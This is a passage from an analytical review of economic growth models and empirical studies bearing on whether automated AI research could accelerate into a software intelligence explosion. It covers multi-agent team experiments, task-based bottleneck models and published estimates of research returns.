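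In the same model, an AI tool that makes every researcher more productive by a fixed factor raises the level of technology once, whereas one that gives researchers access to a larger share of existing knowledge lowers β and so permanently raises the growth rate. If β fell from 0.5 to 0.25, for example, long-run growth would double.

The model requires β to be below 1, since otherwise researchers would know fewer ideas as the stock of ideas grew. The estimate for the whole economy, about 3, is far above that limit. AI research could be an exception, but the model provides no evidence that it is.

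Agrawal and colleagues extend the model to teams. When θ is positive, merging two teams more than doubles their discoveries, because doubling the knowledge squares the number of possible combinations. This holds only if the members know different things. If their knowledge overlaps completely, a team of any size discovers no more than one member would. Copies of one model with the same information come close to this case. Agents with different training, tools or experimental results could contribute more.

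### Task-specific services and general agents

Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many task-specific AI services could automate research without a general agent that rewrites itself. One service might propose designs, another test them, and others train new models. Since some services would develop new services, the collection could keep improving even if no single system improved itself.

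The growth equations depend on how much each advance adds to research effort, not on whether one agent or a collection of services is improving, though that difference may matter a great deal for safety. The example with fixed compute suggests that for growth to accelerate, Drexler's services would have to get better or use less compute, as well as become more numerous.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, compares tools with agents in a model of US economic output. In "Tool World", narrow AI systems make human workers and researchers more productive but never replace them. In "Agent World", general AI systems can do any human job, including research, and can copy themselves. Across many simulations of 2025 to 2045 with different assumptions, Agent World's output grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster, and its economy was three to four times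 as large by 2045.

A few extreme simulations account for much of that gap. The median difference in growth was 2.6 percentage points, which would make an economy about 1.7 times as large after 20 years. The advantage reached 25 percentage points or more by 2045 in simulations where AI agents made up at least 90% of the research workforce, but was much smaller where people did more of the work. In about 2% of simulations, Tool World grew faster because the other scenario had inefficient agents and too little compute.

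The comparison between Tool World and Agent World is weaker evidence about specialisation than their names suggest. By definition, the number of people limits growth in Tool World, so Agent World has an advantage that doesn't depend on its AI being general. Drexler's services would be as narrow as the tools in Tool World, yet together they could replace human researchers. In addition, Sytsma's model measures economic output rather than AI capabilities, and output could grow much more slowly or much later.

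### What copies add

In Jones's equation, the duplication parameter λ determines how much extra copies of an agent help. A hundred times as many agents make discoveries ten times as fast if λ is 0.5, but only about three times as fast if λ is 0.25.

Jones's equation assumes that λ is the same for ten agents as for ten million, which may be wrong for copies of one model. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies a statistical formula for correlated observations to AI agents. If the correlation between any two agents' answers is c, N agents provide as much evidence as N/(1 + (N−1)c) independent ones.

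| Number of agents | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between agents is a constant c, the effective number of agents never exceeds 1/c. This is worse than the case of any fixed λ above zero, where enough copies would always overcome the duplication.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30 agents, mostly copies of small open models. In a debate, each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer twice after seeing the others'. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents produced hardly more diversity than one. On mathematical word problems, they were worth about 1.8 independent agents, compared with about 6 when they revised without seeing each other's answers. When agents revised alone, the effective number grew roughly with the fourth root of team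 size, which resembles a λ of 0.25. Mixing models from different families raised the limit on the effective number of agents, but changing how the agents communicated did not.

Some of this agreement is harmless, because agents that know the right answer will all give it. But the agents tended to get the same questions wrong, and adding more copies cannot correct a mistake they all make. Exam questions are also a poor stand-in for research, where there may be many good next steps and agents can learn from different experiments.

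### When teams of agents do better

A team can still outperform a single agent if the work divides well. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising a small team. The study used nine models from three companies and six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations, and gave the single agent as many reasoning steps as the whole team. The table shows how the best and worst types of team scored relative to the single agent.

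| Tasks | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The average effect of using a team of agents instead of a single agent was close to zero. Financial analysis suited teams because one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted an object in three steps, in a fixed order. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages about steps that needed no discussion.

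Teams also tended to help less when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the tasks. Better models could therefore reduce the value of teamwork on any given set of tasks, though they would make harder tasks worth attempting. The numbers for software and command-line work are rough because Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks for each, and no team had more than four agents.

Whether teams beat a single agent also depends on which resource is held equal in the comparison. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave both sides the same limit on the text they could generate while thinking. On questions that required several facts in sequence, a single agent usually matched or beat all five team designs. *PACE* (2026) breaks these results down by the size of the limit. Debating teams led by 7.7 percentage points with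 100 tokens (short pieces of text) for thinking, too few for either side to finish its reasoning. They were about one point behind with 500 tokens, and two to four points behind with 1,000 or more. Communication also uses more tokens in larger teams. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that token use grew with the square of the number of agents, while performance rose to a peak and then declined.

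### Teams on research tasks

Teams look better in experiments closer to AI research. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) gave a team of nine agents the task of improving the training program for a small language model. Three agents analysed results and proposed experiments, and six ran them. Each experiment changed the program and trained the model for five minutes on one chip. The team needed 34 experiments to reach a level of accuracy that a single agent reached after 65.

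The difference grew once the easy improvements were gone. Starting from a program the team had already improved, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while the single agent found none in 100. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and never tried the change that gave the team its first success. When Gao and colleagues stopped the agents from seeing each other's results, the team's improvement over the original program fell by about a quarter. It fell by as much when the agents could communicate but had to stay in fixed groups.

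Gao and colleagues matched only the number of experiments, so the team used more tokens than the single agent. Their result therefore shows that a team can choose better experiments, which is valuable if chips for experiments are the scarce resource. It does not show that nine agents use a fixed total amount of compute better than one.

*AReaL-RSI* (2026) separates the effect of specialisation from that of communication. Agents tried to speed up kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Agents that had specialised roles and shared their findings produced kernels that ran in 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those from agents that only shared findings. This is the most direct evidence in this section that using different kinds of agents helps, but the benefit varied widely between tasks.

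Agents that share information can still duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four agents shared their notes and past attempts while working on a piece of software. Within 13 minutes, two of them separately built the same two features, and the second versions did not improve the best score. In one case, the first agent had announced its plan in a note that the other did not reread. The agents could see from the shared records what others had finished, but could not reliably see what others were about to do.

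An agent's record of its own work can also limit its progress. According to *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running one agent for longer and running several in parallel both stop improving results under a fixed budget, while each agent bases every new proposal on an ever longer history. Four communicating agents that discarded some of this history did best on all four tasks, beating the strongest alternative by 1.9% to 15%.

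The best way to arrange agents seems to depend on how much time and compute is available. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compared three arrangements for improving machine-learning programs in a limited time. Agents that explored separately and then pooled their results were the most reliable for many quick, shallow improvements. Teams of expert agents that consulted before each experiment deliberated more but were less stable. With a larger budget, coordination can delay the point at which independent copies become worthwhile. In *WybeCoder* (2026), agents wrote programs and proofs that the programs were correct. For agents working in sequence, starting a second independent attempt became the better use of compute after about 22 calls to the model. For a team that divided the problem and shared its progress, this took about 1,200 calls.

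Parallel agents can save time even when they don't save compute. *ENPIRE* (2026) gave each agent its own robot and let the agents copy successful training methods from each other. Adding more agents, each with a robot, sharply reduced the time needed to find a method that worked, but the experiment did not test adding agents without adding robots.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert argues that such losses will prevent a runaway acceleration. He accepts that AI is becoming central to developing new models and will make researchers much more productive. But a runaway loop requires each model to bring larger improvements than the last, without the process losing efficiency. Lambert expects repetition and other losses to grow as companies use more compute and agents, so that progress looks closer to linear than exponential.

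Lambert's main example is a data centre with 10,000 AI workers. Because the underlying models are so similar, the workers draw on the same range of solutions, and people still have to direct them. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of several hundred useful tasks a day. He compares this limit to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, no number of parallel workers can make the job more than ten times faster.

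He gives two further reasons. Agents are good at improving a single score, whereas building a leading model requires making many methods work together without damaging other abilities. People inside companies will also keep competing over who gets compute and which projects to back, though he considers this a smaller obstacle.

Growth can accelerate despite losses from duplication. A λ below 1 already represents these losses, and growth still accelerates if β is smaller than λ. Lambert makes the stronger claim that extra agents eventually add almost nothing. That would be true if the correlation between their ideas stayed constant as agents were added, as in the formula that Bertalanič and Fortuna use.

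The best reply to this claim is that the correlation and the need for human direction can both change. The agents in Gao and colleagues' experiment chose their own research directions, formed groups and abandoned unproductive directions without a person or central planner assigning tasks. Specialised roles improved results in *AReaL-RSI*, and mixing model families reduced repetition even in Bertalanič and Fortuna's small models. If more capable AI is also better at dividing up research, λ could rise as the workforce grows.

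The experiments support this reply only at a small scale. The teams on research tasks mostly had between four and nine agents, and they worked to improve a single score, the kind of problem on which Lambert already expects AI to do well. Going from nine agents to 10,000 is about a thousandfold increase, and even a slow decline in the value of each additional agent could make most of them redundant.

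## Partial automation and the tasks that still need people

Even if 10,000 AI agents had 10,000 different sets of ideas, they could still do only the work that AI can do. AI research also involves deciding which experiments should get scarce chips and judging whether a surprising result is real. As long as some of this work needs people, extra agents cannot finish a project by themselves. In the equations in the earlier sections, either AI does all the work or AI and people are freely interchangeable. Neither case describes a company in which AI writes most of the code while people choose what to build.

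### Why the remaining tasks set the pace

Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled production, including the production of ideas, as a large set of complementary tasks, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing too little of another. In his lecture slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones compares such work to a chain with 20 links. Making 17 of them infinitely strong may achieve little, because the chain can still break at the other three.

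Economists call the result the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. When machines make some tasks ever cheaper, the tasks that improve slowly take up a growing share of the cost, and overall progress slows towards their pace. Jones gives the example of computing. He carries 100 million times as many transistors in his pocket as he could have in the early 1970s, but computing still accounts for only a few per cent of US income.

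Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies the task model to AI research. Let α now stand for the share of research tasks that AI can do, L for the number of human researchers, and X for the amount of AI labour, counted in researcher-equivalents. If people concentrate on the tasks that AI cannot do, total research effort is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

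Research tasks are complements here, so the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, lies between 0 and 1. At 0, research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. Closer to 1, a surplus of one task makes up for much of a shortage in another. In the previous section, σ was above 1 because one type of agent could do much of another's work, and adding a type always helped. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) points out that adding a new kind of task could easily reduce output when tasks are complements, because someone has to do it too.

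If AI labour is unlimited, the first term in the brackets disappears and research effort reaches a ceiling:

ceiling = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is what the human staff would achieve without AI. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is 2 times L at σ = 0 and about 6 times L at σ = 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 times L at σ = 0 and about 370 times L at σ = 0.61.

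Two effects multiply to produce the 370-fold gain. People who used to work on everything now concentrate on a tenth of the tasks, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. This tenfold increase is the whole gain at σ = 0, which matches Amdahl's law. The abundant output from the automated 90% of tasks also partly makes up for the scarce output from the rest, which multiplies the gain by about 37.

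The next table shows research effort with limited AI labour as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone, calculated from the same formula with σ = 0.61.

| AI labour, relative to human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

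In the first column, a hundredfold increase in AI labour, from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff, raises research effort by only about a third. In the first row, going from 90% of tasks to 99% adds nothing, because there is too little AI labour to go round. (When AI can do more tasks than its labour can properly cover, people go back to helping with them, and research effort is simply L + X.)

If the share of tasks automated, α, stops rising below 100%, the ceiling stops rising too, and growth eventually fades as ideas become harder to find. This is why Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. A fixed ceiling can still be very high. With λ at 0.6, 370 times the research effort would make discoveries arrive about 35 times as fast at first.

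### Machines and people in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much progress a fixed research budget buys, counting microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators as machines alongside AI. In his model, progress depends on the share of tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how strongly tasks complement one another. His main example corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5.

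Wages make up about two-thirds of spending on research and development, and the other third goes to machines, materials and buildings. If all the non-labour inputs became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast. This formula has the same exponent, 1/(1−σ), as the ceiling above, but it uses shares of spending, which are much easier to observe than shares of tasks. Software cannot replace some equipment, such as telescopes, and if AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

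Extending automation without improving the machines also achieves little. Suppose machines do half the tasks for a third of the money. If machines of the same quality took over the other half, research would again go 2.25 times as fast.

The two changes have a far larger effect together. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the tasks that people now do would make research four times as fast, and automating 90% would make it 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones sets the threshold for "transformative" AI at a tenfold acceleration. To reach it, machines would have to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however productive they are. If they took over 80%, they would need to be only about ten times as productive as today. These gains are immediate and would later shrink as research gets harder.

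The result depends heavily on σ, and there is little direct evidence of its value. Benjamin Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. Inputs were complements in every field, and the typical σ was about 0.5. But the study compared teams made up of different people, so it provides little evidence of how well machines can make up for missing people.

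He also points out that inverting one of the large matrices economists now use would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. In a paper with the same title as his slides, Charles Jones says this is because people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The example is good evidence that speeding up one narrow task is not enough, but weaker evidence about AI that could also choose the hypothesis, because people would no longer have to make that choice. Benjamin Jones himself thinks superintelligent AI might speed up progress enormously in fields that consist almost entirely of thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design, but only modestly in fields that depend on experiments; AI research involves a lot of both.

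### Two conditions for lasting acceleration

Tadepalli's model adds the feedback loop. He starts from the odd implication that, if research labour is treated as a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Dividing research into tasks weakens this implication, because no number of agents can do a task that none of them can do.

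In Tadepalli's model, AI can improve in two ways. Capability, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the output per unit of compute on those tasks. Unlike in ordinary usage, if a model that already writes code starts to write better code at the same cost, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency. The company's stock of inference compute is fixed, so AI labour, X, grows only when efficiency does.

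Both depend on the general level of AI technology, A:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

efficiency = c × A^η

A 1% rise in A shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ% and raises efficiency by η%. New discoveries follow Jones's 1995 equation, with total research effort, R, in place of the number of researchers.

Neither kind of improvement can sustain acceleration alone. If AI becomes more efficient but the human-only share shrinks too slowly, research effort reaches the ceiling and growth slows to the pace that human labour allows. If AI can do more tasks but does not become more efficient, the same AI labour is spread over more work. Research effort can then never exceed L + X, so the company's proportional growth fades, as it would in an economy with a constant number of researchers.

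Tadepalli expresses the two requirements as returns, like the return *r* in the earlier sections:

efficiency return = λη/β

capability return = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency return is how many times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If η is 1, it equals λ/β, the *r* of the simple model. The capability return is how many times the ceiling doubles for the same doubling of effort. Growth keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. In the long run, the smaller return alone determines how strongly growth accelerates, so even a very high capability return cannot make up for an efficiency return of 0.9.

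Progress could still speed up for years even if the two conditions aren't both met. In the table above, when AI labour is 100 times the human staff, raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 99% increases research effort about eighteenfold, with no gain in efficiency. Research would go much faster for a time and then slow down, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

### Estimating a share that nobody can observe

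Technology has no natural unit in this model, so nobody can measure μ, η or β separately. But if research effort and technology both grow at steady rates for some period, each return equals a ratio of growth rates, which is easier to estimate. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. The capability return is the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by (1−σ) times the growth rate of research effort.

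Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. He combines four published estimates of efficiency growth and gets about 2.5-fold a year. He gives half the weight to an estimate based on the falling cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The remaining weight goes to three estimates based on training.

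The human-only share is harder to estimate, because there is no complete list of AI research tasks and no record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research and development into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has taken over each, but it has published only totals. Tadepalli therefore infers the share from METR's time horizon. He assumes that an AI system with a four-hour horizon can do every task that takes a skilled person up to four hours, and none that takes longer. He then needs to know how much research work consists of tasks of each length.

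For long tasks, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the share of working hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). This share falls by the same factor whenever T doubles. He estimates k at 1.31 from the 96 of METR's own tasks for which METR measured how long people took. At that value, AI takes over about 60% of the work that still needs people each time the horizon doubles.

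| Time horizon | Work still done by people, compared with a four-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 100% |
| 8 hours | 40% |
| 16 hours | 16% |
| 32 hours | 7% |

In the METR data that Tadepalli uses, the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Part of this growth came from additional training compute, which he holds fixed, so he counts only the 46% attributed to better algorithms in one published estimate. On these assumptions, better algorithms alone automate about 69% of the remaining human-only work each year.

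### The estimated returns

In Tadepalli's central estimates, both returns are above 1. Doubling cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient and raises the ceiling about elevenfold. He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing the six inputs for each one at random from ranges based on the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | Median of simulations | 95% of simulations | Simulations above 1 |
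|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The 49% is the share of draws that produce a software intelligence explosion, Tadepalli's term for self-sustaining acceleration, when values are drawn from ranges he chose to span the existing estimates. He warns that it is not the probability of such an explosion. Different but equally defensible ranges would change the figure, and he thinks the data from past AI development are too noisy to support a precise probability even if the model is right.

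The 49% also includes very slight accelerations. If the smaller return is 1.07, doubling cumulative research effort raises the growth rate by only about 5%.

He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since its return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. When the simulations are ranked by their rate of efficiency progress, both conditions held in none of the slowest fifth and 85% of the fastest fifth.

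Tadepalli suggests that governments wanting to slow AI progress should target efficiency first. At his central estimate, cutting the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent self-sustaining acceleration in the model. If the true return were at the top of his range, the necessary cut would be about 60%, so the 6% figure is a poor guide to how hard such a policy would be.

### Weak points in the estimate

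A task's length is a questionable measure of its difficulty. A research leader might take an hour to choose between three directions for the next six months. Judged by length alone, a model with a two-hour time horizon could make that choice, although good judgement of this kind may take a person years to acquire. METR's tasks are also tidier than most research. Of the 16 features METR uses to rate how messy a task is, the average task has about three and none has more than eight. Even if AI could do every task of this kind, people might still have to do the research that is less well defined.

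The length of a task also depends on how someone divides the work. A six-month project might count as one long task or as hundreds of short ones, plus the work of coordinating them. The time horizon understates what AI can take over if a company can split projects into pieces that agents can do, but overstates it if most of the difficulty lies in coordinating the pieces.

The estimated distribution of long tasks is based on very little data. Only 15 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, k falls from 1.31 to 0.52, which would mean each doubling of the horizon removes only 30% of the remaining human work. The central value may well be too high, because METR estimated the length of most very long tasks without timing anyone, and leaving those tasks out makes long tasks look rarer than they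 are.

The capability condition can hold despite a good deal of this error. With the other inputs at their central values, it holds as long as k is above about 0.38. If research needed its tasks in fixed proportions, so that σ was 0, k would have to be above about 0.97. Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ comes from Epoch's model of the whole economy, and no direct estimate exists for human and AI researchers.

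His treatment of research taste, the ability to pick promising directions, could lead to errors either way. He assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task, so an AI with poor taste can make up for it with more compute. He acknowledges that his objection about students and Radford still applies within a single task. Conversely, the model would treat AI with better taste than any person only as more efficient, so it leaves out any acceleration from superhuman judgement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives that possibility a large role.

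Constant elasticities are another strong assumption. In the model, each 1% improvement in technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by the same percentage, and that share never reaches zero. If 1% of tasks always needed people instead, the capability condition would eventually fail. But at σ = 0.61 the ceiling would be about 134,000 times what the human staff could do alone, so progress might accelerate for a very long time first. At σ = 0, the ceiling would be only 100 times what they could do alone. If AI took over every task, there would be no human bottleneck and only the efficiency condition would matter. Tadepalli says that studying full automation would require a different model.

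He also leaves out companies' training and experiment compute, though he regards experiment compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Even without a bottleneck, counting experiment compute as part of research effort raises the growth of effort from 2.4-fold to about 3.2-fold a year and lowers the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.80. The return would also be lower if AI had already done a substantial part of the research in this period, because effort would have grown faster than staff numbers. It would be higher if staff growth had recently sped up and efficiency had not yet caught up, because the method assumes steady growth. With a central estimate this close to 1, any of these corrections could determine whether the return is above or below the threshold.

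### How quickly the weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti use the same kind of model for the whole US economy and expect a much slower acceleration. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and set σ at 0.3. If software became infinitely productive, US output would rise by less than 1%, because software makes up about 2% of the economy. If AI did half of the work that now earns wages, also with infinite productivity, output would rise by a little under 20%.

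These numbers are low partly because the calculation leaves everyone else's work unchanged. If the people and machines that AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the second gain would be nearly 80%. The research ceiling assumes this reallocation, which is why its exponent is 1/(1−σ) while Jones and Tonetti's is σ/(1−σ). Moving a programmer to experiment design is probably easier than moving an accountant to nursing, so the assumption may be more reasonable inside an AI company than across the whole economy.

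Their historical results support the view that machines help most by taking on new tasks. If US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, but existing machines had kept improving as they did, at least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. This share falls to 57% at σ = 0.1. It also depends on ChatGPT's estimates of how many tasks machines did in each period. If the rate of automation was half what ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines' and people's annual productivity growth shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

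Jones and Tonetti simulate a future economy in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes can become infinite around 2060, but only if machines eventually take over every task. They describe these numbers as preliminary. In the January version, they used a σ of 0.5 and calculated that output in 2040 would be only 4% higher than without the acceleration.

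In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) cites that 4% and attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. But people who accept weak links can still disagree about how fast AI will remove them. In *weak links and limits to economic growth*, Bayesian Investor (2026) objects that growth reaches only 13% by 2040 even in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner.

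The two models differ greatly in how quickly automation takes over tasks from people. In Jones and Tonetti's data, the share of tasks that people do fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or by about 1.7% a year. In Tadepalli's central estimate, better algorithms alone remove 69% of the remaining human-only research work every year. Some of the gap is plausible, because AI research happens mostly on computers, while the wider economy includes work such as childcare and construction. But Jones and Tonetti's rate relies on a chatbot's interpretation of economic history, and Tadepalli's relies on the lengths of a few dozen benchmark tasks. Neither is based on observing what researchers at an AI company still do themselves.

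Growth is slow in Jones and Tonetti's simulations partly because of weak links and partly because they set the difficulty parameter, β, at 3, the estimate for the economy as a whole. If AI research has a much lower β, it could accelerate sooner than the economy does, even if weak links constrain it just as much.

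## How fast AI research meets diminishing returns

The β of 3 that Jones and Tonetti use describes a whole economy, and β can be very different for individual technologies. Whether the feedback loop accelerates depends on the return to research, *r*, not on β alone. In computer chips, for example, *r* has been far above 1 even though research has become much harder.

### The example of computer chips

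In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb asked how much research various industries need to sustain their progress. One of their examples is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sustaining that pace takes 18 times as much research as it did in 1971, according to Goldschlag and Ozimek in an article for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank. Bloom and colleagues measured research by dividing total spending by the average cost of a skilled worker, so their measure includes equipment as well as people.

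The 18-fold increase suggests that a feedback loop in chip design would have strengthened rather than faded. Between 1971 and 2014, the years that Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while yearly research effort doubled about four times, so *r* was about 5. If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the research workforce, progress would have accelerated sharply. The fact that ideas are getting harder to find shows only that β is above 0, not that such a loop would fade.

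Goldschlag and Ozimek doubt that ideas are getting harder to find in general. They cite a study by Teresa Fort, Goldschlag and others of more than four decades of data on firms' research spending, patents and growth. It found that firms got at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that each idea added about as much to a firm's growth. Growth slowed because of trends that affected all firms, whatever their ideas. If so, the economy-wide β of 3 is probably too high, because it attributes to research a slowdown that had other causes. The finding matters less for chips, where Bloom and colleagues measured progress by counting transistors.

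### Why the estimates need steady growth

Researchers usually estimate *r* for AI by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that triples every year grows at ln 3, or about 1.1. In Jones's equation, this ratio equals *r* only while efficiency grows at a steady rate.

When effort starts growing faster or slower, efficiency growth takes time to adjust, and the ratio between them is misleading in the meantime. Suppose a field has a true *r* of 0.7 and a λ of 0.6, with effort growing 2.7-fold a year and efficiency doubling. If the growth rate of effort suddenly doubles, to 7.2-fold a year, an analyst who looks only at the next twelve months will calculate an *r* of 0.45. If the growth rate of effort halves instead, to 1.6-fold a year, the analyst will calculate 1.24 and wrongly conclude that the field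 is above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues consider steady growth a reasonable approximation for the past, because algorithmic progress has been smooth, but they don't expect the approximation to hold if AI speeds up research. They quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A ratio calculated from 2026 data could easily be too low.

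The two growth rates should also cover the same years, but often don't. Tadepalli uses staff growth since late 2022, but his main measure of efficiency runs from April 2024 to November 2025, and his other three measures go back to about 2012.

### The published estimates

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated an *r* of 0.83 for computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Two further estimates come from the research organisation Forethought. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, divides rates of improvement in different areas of software by the growth of research inputs. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses an estimate based on computer vision (software that interprets images).

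In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three areas of AI research. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers in each area.

| Estimate | Area | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1 to 4 |
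| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below 1. Among the statistical estimates, only the range for language models, the area closest to current AI research, is entirely above 1, though its lower end is only just above.

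The ranges also mean different things. Ho and Whitfill give 90% credible intervals, which have a 90% chance of containing the true value if their model and data are right. Tadepalli calculated the chess range from a reported standard error of 0.15. Davidson and Houlden chose a range and treated equal proportional steps within it as equally likely. On that assumption, the chance that *r* exceeds 1 is about 58%, but that figure depends as much on the limits they chose as on any data.

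These estimates are also not independent of each other. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that both Forethought papers draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, and Ho co-authored the chess estimate and the three in the last rows.

The numbers behind Ho and Whitfill's estimates give a further reason for caution. Chan and colleagues average them across the three areas and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. This λ means that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries arrive 2.6 times as fast, though duplicated work should make the gain less than twofold. This may be because author counts leave out something that grew at the same time, such as compute. It may also be because many pairs of λ and β with the same ratio fit a period of steady growth almost equally well. In that case *r* could be about right, but λ would be a poor guide to the speed of any acceleration. With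 *r* at about 1.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before if λ is 1.40, and 89% as long if λ is 0.6.

### How quickly methods improve

Researchers disagree about the numerator of the ratio by a wide margin. The next table converts their estimates of algorithmic progress into yearly improvements.

| What the researchers tracked | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
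| Compute to reach a fixed accuracy in classifying images | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Compute for the first stage of training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score in science, without hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Whole process of building a model, estimate from 2025 | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 |
| Training compute to reach a given capability, Epoch estimate from 2025 | 6.3-fold | – |
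| Whole process of building a model, Epoch estimate from 2026 | Tenfold | – |

The 2.7-fold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues round to three, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and others. They compared 231 models and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months. Their measure covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It leaves out later stages of training and the tools that let a model work as an agent, where developers have since made large gains.

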